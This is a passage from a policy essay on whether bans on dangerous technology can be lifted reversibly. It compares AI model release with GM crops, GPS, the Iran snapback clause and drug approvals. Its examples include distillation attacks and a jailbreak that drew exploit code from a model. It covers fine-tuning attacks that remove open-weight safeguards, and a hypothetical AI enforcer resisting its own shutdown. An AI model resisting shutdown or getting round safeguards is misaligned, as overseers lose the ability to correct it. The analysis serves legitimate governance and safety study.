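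Better defences do seem to help. Infobae reports that Zhipu first tried to extract the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, found it too well protected and switched to an older model. That would let a provider reserve its strongest protection for the abilities it most wants to contain. But rivals can also obtain a model's outputs without an account. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers buy records of legitimate customers' conversations with the models, and no provider can recall those records. The same article cites a South China Morning Post claim that Thinking Machines used several models, including one from Moonshot, to generate early training data for Inkling. If so, an ability taken from one hosted model could reach the public through another company's open weights.

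Distillation still damages recall less than a leak of weights does, because the copying takes time and is incomplete. A rival that loses access halfway through a campaign keeps only the answers it has collected. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. A provider that limits how much any customer can extract and watches for coordinated accounts can therefore preserve some of the probability of recall, even if it can't stop distillation altogether.

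### Modified organisms and a satellite signal

European law on genetically modified organisms has required staged release for decades. Under the "step by step" principle in Directive 2001/18/EC, developers may reduce containment and increase the scale of release only gradually, and only if an evaluation of the earlier steps shows that the next one is safe for human health and the environment. A modified crop normally goes from the laboratory or greenhouse to small field trials, then to larger ones, and finally to the market. According to the directive's preamble, this is necessary because living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, so the effects of releasing them may be irreversible.

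Permission to market an organism lasts at most ten years before renewal, and the holder must monitor for harm. A member state can provisionally restrict a product if new information suggests a risk. These provisions let authorities stop seed sales, but they may not be able to remove genes that have already spread to wild relatives. The directive is more definite than Thinking Machines' framework in making each step conditional on an evaluation of the last, but it leaves how much evidence is needed to case-by-case assessment.

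A larger step can reveal harms that a smaller one misses, as British crop trials showed. In the Farm Scale Evaluations, from 2000 to 2003, researchers grew genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops on more than 200 fields. They found fewer weeds and fewer of some insects in the modified beet and oilseed rape than in conventional varieties, mostly because farmers sprayed them differently, which a greenhouse test of the plants could not have shown. AI models may well also cause harms that depend on how people use them, and these would appear in hosted public use but not in sealed research.

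Staging can also turn into a lasting ban. By the mid-2020s European farmers were growing only one genetically modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize called MON 810. Political opposition explains much of this, and many scientists think the evidence would have justified more approvals. A government that requires an evaluation before each step should therefore set a deadline for it.

When the United States gave civilians more accurate access to the Global Positioning System (GPS), it could at first have withdrawn that access at will. Until 2000 the US Department of Defense degraded the civilian GPS signal, under a policy called Selective Availability, so that enemies could not use it to guide weapons precisely. Civilian receivers could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. On 1 May 2000 President Bill Clinton ordered an end to the degradation, and accuracy improved overnight to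 about 20 metres or better.

The government could have restored the GPS errors as quickly as it removed them, because every receiver depended on a continuous signal from satellites it controlled. Users of hosted AI similarly depend on a service that the provider controls. The administration had also shown that it could deny the GPS signal in a particular region, which made lifting the restriction safer because the government could respond to a local threat without cutting off every ship, aircraft and driver in the world.

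The restriction had already been losing its effect. Ground stations at known locations could measure the deliberate error and broadcast corrections, and the US Coast Guard ran one such service. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the US military had turned the error off because it was short of military receivers and its soldiers were using civilian ones.

In 2007, after seven years of experience with the accurate signal, the government announced that the next generation of satellites, GPS III, would be built without the ability to degrade the civilian signal. It said this would remove a source of uncertainty for users worldwide. The older satellites still had the ability, so the option of withdrawing accurate access disappeared gradually as new ones replaced them.

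The decision points to a drawback of reversible access that the earlier calculations left out. People invest less in a service if its owner can withdraw it, and some build alternatives, as Europe did with its Galileo satellites. Businesses that prefer open weights to hosted models often worry about losing access too. A government that keeps the power to recall a model could reduce this problem by stating in advance the narrow grounds on which it would use that power.

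### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Even if no one can recall published weights, developers might make them safer to publish. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Developers have to do this before training, so one that discovers a problem just before publication may have to retrain the model from scratch.

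In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters each, removing documents related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. The models trained on the filtered data showed far less knowledge of these threats and performed as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

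The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of such text. Filtering was more than ten times as effective as the defences that developers add after training. The test is demanding because it gives the attacker the weights and a large supply of relevant text.

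The result may not hold for larger models, which may reconstruct more from the harmless documents that remain. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, is almost a hundred times the size of the models tested. Casper and colleagues also report that when OpenAI's researchers examined gpt-oss, they found that filtering its data had been ineffective. Details of the filter may explain why the results differ, but developers seldom disclose enough about their methods to tell.

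A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the models answered questions about biological threats well when they were given the relevant text, as they would be with web search. A model without background knowledge might be worse at finding and judging such text, as a layperson is, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

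Filtering seems to work for technical fields that depend on particular facts, such as protocols and experimental results. It works less well for simple tendencies, such as a willingness to insult people. Hacking is a difficult intermediate case, because attacking a program takes much the same knowledge as repairing it. Hacking is also the danger where open models have advanced fastest, and filtering may do little about it without also making the model worse at useful work.

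Some of the most favourable assessments of data filtering come from people involved in the research. O'Brien and Casper led the *Deep Ignorance* study and are also listed first on the 2026 review. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks filtering as one of the two most important techniques for open models, along with audits in which testers have full access to the weights. But the institute also took part in the study, and describes its ratings as best guesses. Anthropic, which was not part of the study, also found that filtering reduced harmful abilities while preserving useful ones.

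### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers leave the knowledge in the model but train it so that its safeguards are hard to remove. For example, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to a model with 8 billion parameters. During training, the researchers repeatedly simulated attacks and rewarded the model for keeping its safeguards. They reported that the safeguards survived attacks of up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

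The safeguards proved less durable when others tested them. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat this defence and another like it. Casper and colleagues find that developers often report that their defences resist thousands of steps or examples, but when other researchers attack, the best defence lasts only several hundred steps. Defences that resist attack for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

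The number of steps can make a defence sound stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues point out that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The same is true for filtered models, except that the attacker must also obtain suitable training text, and nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is. A defence that costs an attacker $50 might discourage a curious teenager, but not a group that can afford laboratory equipment.

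Publication also gives attackers unlimited time to work on their own copies, using methods that did not exist when the developer tested the safeguards. Once one attacker succeeds, everyone can download the altered version, and the developer cannot send out a repair. A tamper-resistance test therefore shows at best what an attacker could do with the methods known on the day of release, and the safeguards will become less likely to hold over time.

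Filtering and tamper resistance can lower the chance that an open-weight model is dangerous, or the harm it would do, but they do not raise the recall probability, which stays close to zero. If officials start with a 10 per cent chance of danger, a filter would have to cut it to about 2 per cent to meet the ten-period example's standard for an irreversible step. The *Deep Ignorance* results make such a reduction conceivable for biological threats in small models, but do not establish it for a frontier model that can search the web.

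### Tying weights to licensed hardware

Developers could avoid choosing between hosted access and open weights if they could distribute a model that runs only on approved machines. With *hardware locking*, secure chips check that a model has permission to run on them, and the weights are useless elsewhere. If the permission had to be renewed, a developer or government could recall the model by letting the permission lapse, without having to collect the files.

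Clifford and colleagues proposed ways of doing this in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2025). Casper and colleagues are unsure whether the method could be practical for staged release. Everyone who used the model would need specialised secure hardware, which smaller developers might be unable to afford, and the many people who modify open models use constantly changing software and equipment. Casper and colleagues expect the method to be useful for safety only in niche applications, at best.

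Alternatively, the developer could use homomorphic encryption, which lets a model process inputs while its weights stay encrypted. Users could hold the encrypted file, but only the developer could prepare their inputs, so the developer could withdraw access at any time. Current versions are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters. The *Deep Ignorance* models were at least seventy times larger, though small by the standards of 2025.

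A developer could also give users most of the model's layers and keep the rest on its own computers. This slows the model down because the two parts have to exchange data for every piece of text the model produces. In experiments on small models, attackers have easily reconstructed small hidden parts. Researchers do not yet know how much harder this becomes when the model or the hidden part is larger.

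All three designs keep a recall possible because users still depend on the developer for something, as GPS receivers depend on the satellites. For that reason, Casper and colleagues do not count any of them as open weights in the usual sense. A hardware lock would also face a harsher test than the GPS signal did, because it would have to resist tampering by every owner of an approved machine, including governments with their own chip laboratories, for as long as the model remained dangerous. If anyone extracted a single copy of the weights, it would run on unlocked hardware everywhere.

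## Writing the withdrawal rule and deciding who enforces it

A company that hosts a model can end access to it, but someone has to decide that it should. If a government leaves that decision until harm appears, officials will argue about procedure while the technology spreads. The law or treaty that lifts a ban should include a rule for withdrawing the permission. Its drafters have to choose what triggers a withdrawal, whether the permission lapses or continues if nobody acts, who decides, and how fast. They also have to provide for keeping inspectors, registers and shut-off switches ready through years when nobody needs them.

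A weak rule makes recall less likely even when the technology is easy to control. Suppose a shutdown would work 95 per cent of the time, but the chance that anyone would order it is only 60 per cent. The chance of a successful recall is then 57 per cent, which in the ten-period example raises the required odds of safety from about 7 to 1 to about 24 to 1.

### What should trigger a withdrawal

Withdrawal is easiest to defend in public when harm triggers it, but harm comes late. A test result can trigger withdrawal earlier if the parties have agreed beforehand on the test and the score. Withdrawal can also be triggered by a loss of control, such as a theft of model weights, a rise in the number of untracked chips, or inspectors losing access to a site. This last kind of trigger requires no proof of danger, so it suits technologies whose misuse leaves few traces.

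The faster officials are losing the ability to recall the technology, the lower the chance of danger that should trigger a suspension. Suppose officials have new doubts after one period of use in the ten-period example. They can suspend use for a period while research establishes whether the technology is dangerous, or allow another period of use, which would also establish this. If a later recall is certain to work, they should suspend use once the chance of danger exceeds 16.7 per cent. If waiting would cut the chance of a successful recall to one half, they should suspend use above 3.8 per cent.

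A government that suspends use at a 3.8 per cent probability of harm will stop something harmless about 25 times in 26. A trigger this sensitive is tolerable only if suspensions are short and the rule specifies how users regain access.

### What happens when nobody can agree

A *sunset clause* ends a permission on a fixed date unless the authorities renew it. European approvals of genetically modified crops, for example, last ten years. A *snapback* clause restores the old restrictions after a complaint unless the parties agree to keep them lifted. With discretionary withdrawal, the permission continues until a regulator ends it.

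| | Sunset clause | Snapback | Discretionary withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a deadlock | Permission ends on the date | Permission ends after a complaint | Permission continues |
| Who can bring about withdrawal | Anyone able to block renewal | Any party entitled to complain | The regulator |
| Speed | Up to the whole term | Weeks, once someone complains | Days to years |
| Main weakness | Too slow for a sudden danger | Disputes about who may complain and whether the complaint is valid | Delay favours whoever sells the technology |

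An end date does not guarantee a serious review. Section 702, an American surveillance law, has had one since Congress passed it in 2008, and Congress renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The default outcome also depends on whether the end date applies to a permission, in which case the ban returns, or to a restriction, which then lifts regardless of what anyone has learned by then.

### Iran's snapback clause

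The best-known snapback clause concerned uranium enrichment, in which centrifuges raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors use low-enriched uranium, while weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. From 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions when it did not.

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers and the European Union to accept limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement, known as the JCPOA, permitted some enrichment. Iran could keep 6,104 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, and enrich with 5,060 of them for ten years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. For 15 years it could hold no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. These limits were meant to ensure that Iran would need more than a year to produce enough material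 for one bomb, a period known as its *breakout time*.

The Security Council suspended its old sanctions through resolution 2231. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to propose it. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned at midnight after the thirtieth day.

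This reversed the usual effect of the veto. A permanent member can normally block new sanctions, but here it could only block sanctions relief from continuing. Russia could not use its veto to protect Iran, and a single dissatisfied permanent member could bring the sanctions back.

The clause had two limits that drafters of an AI agreement might copy without noticing the drawbacks. First, restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had signed legally during the sanctions relief. An equivalent exemption for existing AI contracts could leave a withdrawn model in use for years. Second, the snapback power expired with the rest of the resolution after ten years.

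Other parts of the deal expired too. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* quotes President Obama admitting that by years 13 to 15 the breakout time "would have shrunk almost down to zero". FDD's *Nuclear proliferation* records that in April 2026 President Trump objected to an American proposal to halt Iranian enrichment for 20 years because he disliked the time limit.

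### Six years from breach to snapback

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Brewer, in *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, dates Iran's first breaches to mid-2019. By January 2020 Iran had stopped recognising most of the limits on enrichment. In April 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent, and its estimated breakout time fell to a couple of months.

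The United States tried to use the snapback clause in August 2020, but most Council members replied that it had given up that right by leaving the Iran nuclear deal. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, did not use the clause until August 2025, weeks before it expired. The Council failed to extend the sanctions relief on 19 September. A second attempt a week later failed by four votes to nine, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as restored on 27 September.

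The decision to start the procedure took six years, after which the procedure ran for about a month, as designed. European governments had reasons to wait, since they hoped to revive the deal and Iran had warned that it would treat snapback as grounds to stop complying. A government that wants to keep negotiating may always find such reasons. Drafters could reduce the delay by having some events, such as a refusal to admit inspectors for 60 days, start the process even if no one files a complaint.

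### Knowledge that the resolutions could not remove

By the time the sanctions returned, Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Brewer wrote in 2021 that analysts had once assumed Iran would rely on its IR-1s in a breakout because it had little experience with newer types. After months of running newer machines, especially the IR-2m, Iran was becoming confident enough to use them. It would keep that confidence even if the machines were removed, so he warned that it might be impossible to restore a one-year breakout time without tighter limits than those of 2015.

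Other analysts also distinguished between what Iran could undo and what it could not. The Arms Control Association (2022), which supported the deal, thought Iran could reverse most of its breaches within three months but would keep the expertise it had gained. JINSA (2022), an American group critical of the deal, estimated that restoring the original limits would leave a breakout time of about six and a half months, assuming Iran stored its advanced centrifuges and could reinstall them. By its figures, the stored machines would have almost twice the capacity of the ones the deal left running. Destroying them would therefore have recovered some, but not all, of the lost time.

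Israel and the United States tried to remove the programme by force, bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, before the sanctions returned. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, said in an interview quoted by KYMA that "you cannot disinvent this". In the same interview, he thought Iran could have a few groups of centrifuges enriching uranium again within months (Michigan Public, 2025). After a second, larger campaign began in 2026, he said the strikes had set the programme back considerably but Iran still had the knowledge and industrial ability to rebuild, according to CBS News' *U.N. nuclear watchdog chief says "a lot has survived"*.

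Some knowledge may still have been lost. The attackers killed nuclear scientists, and experts quoted by WWBL said Iran could replace the people more easily than their expertise. Brewer argued in 2021 that earlier assassinations and the theft of Iran's nuclear archive might have set back its ability to design a weapon, even while its enrichment advanced. The design work had stopped in 2003, so few people had practised it, whereas hundreds of technicians were running centrifuges every day. This fits the wider evidence that tacit knowledge survives through use.

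The relaxation was only partly responsible for this learning. The 2015 deal restricted work on advanced centrifuges, and Iran did most of that work after the United States had left. Bunn (2026), in *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*, says the American withdrawal freed Iran to develop them. The original ban had not worked well either, since Iran had installed thousands of centrifuges in defiance of it, including six groups of IR-2ms that it had not yet switched on. The snapback clause restored legal duties that Iran had already ignored once, and by then Iran knew more about centrifuges.

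### Enforcement bodies that nobody restarted

The restored sanctions also lacked the bodies meant to monitor them. The Council's sanctions committee for Iran became defunct after 2015. It formally returned with the sanctions, but a year later it had no chair or panel of experts, as The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) describes. Russia and China maintain that the snapback was invalid and that resolution 2231 expired in October 2025. In September 2026 they vetoed an American resolution on the expert panel, although 11 members voted for it, according to Enikos' *ΟΗΑ*. The sanctions remain in force for the states that recognise them.

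Inspectors know less than they did under the deal. Iran has let them visit undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones. The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear 'non-compliance'* gives the last known stockpile as 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which Grossi says could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the decision. Iran says military strikes make access to the damaged sites impossible and that it will accept verification only within a broader agreement.

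In November the IAEA reported that it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether the plant contained nuclear material (Shapiro, 2026, *UN watchdog raises ‘serious proliferation concern’ over Iranian nuclear facilities*). Inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the first strikes began.

Resolution 2231 removed the veto from the decision to restore sanctions but left the staffing of their enforcement to ordinary procedures. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by keeping the enforcement body running throughout the relaxation, with a budget set for several years, experts who stay in post until replaced, and a chair that rotates automatically. In the meantime, the body could keep the register of chips current and rehearse shutdowns. Inspectors would still need access, which appointment rules cannot guarantee.

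### Makena and the cost of discretion

American drug law shows how slowly a regulator may act when permission continues by default. Under *accelerated approval*, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a trial to confirm that patients benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA may withdraw the approval, but the drug stays on sale until the agency does so or the company gives up the approval itself.

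Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, found that the time from approval to withdrawal for cancer drugs fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over roughly a decade. But when Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim (2021) examined 18 approved uses of cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials had failed, six were still on the label. Companies had withdrawn 11 of the others, and the FDA had revoked one.

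Withdrawing Makena, an injection intended to prevent premature birth, took much longer. The FDA approved it in February 2011. In March 2019 a confirmatory trial in about 1,700 women found that it neither reduced premature births nor improved the health of newborns. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. The agency's advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. Makena stayed on sale until the FDA ended the approval on 6 April 2023, four years after the trial found no benefit.

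That delay came from the manufacturer's right to contest the decision, and from doctors and patients who hoped the drug still helped some women at high risk, for whom there was no other approved drug. Controlling the product did not add to the delay, because patients needed a new dose every week and a few identifiable companies supplied it. The FDA might have moved faster if the drug had been killing people, so the case is better evidence about weak or disputed dangers than about obvious ones.

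Under a sunset clause, approval would have lapsed unless a trial confirmed the benefit by a set date. The manufacturer would then have wanted the trial to finish quickly, instead of gaining from the delay. But patients could have lost a useful drug if the trial ran slowly. Congress chose a middle course in December 2022, when it gave the FDA a faster withdrawal procedure and let it require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

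### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government can also withdraw a hosted AI model within hours. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected defenders. Three days later, the US government applied export controls, effective immediately, that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

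The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same in its tests, and that the method exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusually dangerous. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the method more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access returned the next day.

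McCann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that the interruption lasted 19 days and that the Department of Commerce issued the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

Most of the detail comes from Anthropic, which has a strong incentive to present the episode as an overreaction. If its account is right, the order was a false alarm, though it did lead to a repair. Either way, the suspension is good evidence that a government can recall a hosted model quickly. It is weaker evidence that a government could do the same with a model people rely on, because this one had been public for only three days.

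The order also covered a group of users the provider could not identify. A withdrawal rule should use categories the provider can apply, such as particular accounts, abilities or regions, and officials should rehearse using them. Unlike the suspension, the eventual repair blocked only one kind of request and passed it to an older model, so customers could keep using Fable 5 for everything else.

Anthropic notes that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a *jailbreak*, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon method would apparently score low on added ability. The withdrawal rule could use these scores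 as a trigger, but companies that sell models should not be the only ones assigning them.

### Users who want the model back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been public for 15 months, and many users protested. Some missed a tool that suited their work, and others described losing a friend or companion. Within about a day OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and it did.

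Nobody had ordered this withdrawal or declared GPT-4o dangerous, so OpenAI gave up little by reversing it. The company had full technical control, a replacement it considered better, and no legal obstacle, yet it backed down almost at once. A minister who wanted to withdraw a popular model because of a risk most users had never seen would face the same anger, and complaints from businesses that had built products on it.

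Attachment can fade, however. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Most people had already moved to newer models by then, and OpenAI said only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Advance notice and a good substitute make a recall easier, but an urgent danger may leave no time for notice. A government could require providers of widely used models to keep an older, safer model ready to take over, and require hospitals, banks and similar users to test the switch every year.

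Officials should also expect false alarms to make later suspensions harder to order, because people may come to regard suspensions as mistakes. This is a reason to decide on narrow triggers and automatic defaults early, while few people depend on the technology and would lose from its withdrawal.

### AI systems as enforcers

All these rules assume that someone can still control the technology when the order comes. Once model weights have spread, human inspectors cannot watch every computer able to run them. An AI system might be able to, by continuously reading chip registers and power records, tracking purchases, and inspecting software on private machines. If that worked, a government could restore a ban even after the weights had spread, so it could demand less evidence before lifting one.

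In the ten-period example, a step with a 5 per cent chance of recall is justified only if the odds of safety are at least about 48 to 1. If an AI enforcer raised the chance of recall to 80 per cent, odds of 14 to 1 would be enough. But a government that lifts a ban today would be relying on an enforcer that nobody has built. If the enforcer has a 50 per cent chance of existing when needed, the overall chance of recall is 42.5 per cent and the required odds are about 31 to 1. The enforcer would make no difference for a terminal harm unless it could prevent the first use.

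Monitoring private computers would also produce many false accusations. Suppose there are two billion of them, and 1,000 hold a forbidden model. An enforcer that finds 99 per cent of the copies and wrongly flags one innocent machine in 10,000 would find 990 copies and flag about 200,000 innocent machines. Roughly 200 innocent owners would face a search for every guilty one. The enforcer would also miss ten copies, which would be enough to undo the recall.

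The enforcer could watch only large clusters and new chips, which would spare most private owners. That would help against a model that needs a lot of hardware, but not against one that runs on a desktop computer. Extending the search to biology would also mean watching laboratories.

A system able to restore the ban by policing the world's computers might itself be more capable than the ban allows. Its builders would then have to relax the ban to create it, and if the project went wrong, they would not yet have the means to restore the ban.

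### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the case for such surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a future one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. A few people among billions would want to use one, and arresting them afterwards would be too late.

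Bostrom argues that three conditions expose civilisation to black balls. States can't reliably prevent a small group from committing a crime, the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that some would choose mass destruction. Changing motives enough seems hopeless when a single exception is fatal. Stopping all research that might produce a black ball seems nearly as hard. That leaves much stronger preventive policing, and much stronger global governance to deal with states.

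To show how far this might go, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would screen the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He presents this as a thought experiment and says that such a system could bring terrible abuses. He concludes that if the world is vulnerable in this way, the ability to establish such policing quickly would be very valuable.

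Critics can reject the condition. Nobody has shown that any possible technology would let individuals devastate civilization, and a government could cite the possibility to justify almost any intrusion. Defences may also improve along with attacks, as they do when companies use AI to repair software before criminals find the flaws. Bostrom himself favours speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Surveillance could itself cause a catastrophe, because whoever controlled it could permanently suppress opposition. A decision-maker would need to compare that risk with the danger of the technology, and there is little evidence for estimating either.

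His argument implies that officials who think a technology might be a black ball cannot plan to lift the ban first and build the policing afterwards. The policing would have to be ready on the day of release, when its drawbacks would be certain but its benefit still hypothetical. Keeping the existing ban would usually be less intrusive than such policing.

### Enforcers that last

Human regimes tend to weaken because rulers die, successors disagree and officials lose interest. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do all human mental work could remove these sources of change. An institution built on such AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more.

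Their argument begins with the fact that people can copy digital information exactly and correct errors in it. An institution could store a detailed record of its goals in many places, including AI systems that understand what the founders meant. When a new case came up, it could consult those systems instead of relying on a short text whose meaning shifts over the centuries. It could have other copies of an AI worker check that worker's decisions, and reset any worker that began to drift. If it had overwhelming economic and military power, it could also prevent rebellion and survive most natural disasters.

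Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this would be technically feasible. It would require AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, which researchers do not know how to build, and an institution that no rival could challenge. Several institutions might instead keep competing, and some goals might allow for their own revision. An enforcer with subtly flawed goals would be worse still, because error correction would preserve the flaw along with everything else.

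If they are right, the usual assumption that the parties to a ban can agree to lift it no longer holds. Finke notes that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty can end it if they all consent, even if it has no termination clause. But an AI enforcer designed to resist bribery, coups and clever arguments might mistake the parties' sincere and well-informed decision to lift the ban for another attempt at subversion.

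### Bans that nobody can lift

Making either the ban or its removal irreversible is worse than waiting to learn whether the technology is dangerous. Suppose the earlier example, with its 10 per cent chance of danger, continues forever in one-year periods, discounted at 5 per cent a year. Waiting one year, learning the truth and then deciding is worth 180. Lifting the ban irrevocably is worth 84. A permanent ban is worth nothing, because it gives up every benefit in the likely case that the technology is safe. If the possible harm were extinction, a permanent ban would be far better than an irrevocable release, but still worse than a ban that people could lift after learning the truth.

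Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar objection to a permanent ban on AI, apart from the control over people it would require. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they want humanity's descendants to be free to build a flourishing civilisation among the stars.

The makers of an AI enforcer could try to keep it removable by dividing the power to switch it off. Suppose seven states each hold a key, and any five keys together shut it down. No single state could end the ban, but three could preserve it even if the other four wanted to end it. Requiring only four keys would make the ban easier to lift, but it would also make it easier for a hostile majority to shut the enforcer down. If the enforcer instead ran for a fixed term, nobody would have to act to shut it down, but a deadlock over renewal would end enforcement, as the Russian and Chinese vetoes ended hopes for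 the expert panel on Iran.

Finke describes designs that would give states a more direct check on one another. Members of an agreement would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any member could halt the others' development by withholding its key. This would need no global overseer and little surveillance of private life. However, any member could also use its key for blackmail, and the arrangement would cover only hardware that requires the keys.

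Keys and fixed terms constrain an AI enforcer only if it lets people use them. A system that could search every computer and stop any forbidden project might also be able to interfere with its own shutdown. Before giving it that power, its makers would need evidence that it would accept being switched off, and they would have to gather it while they could still switch the system off without its cooperation.
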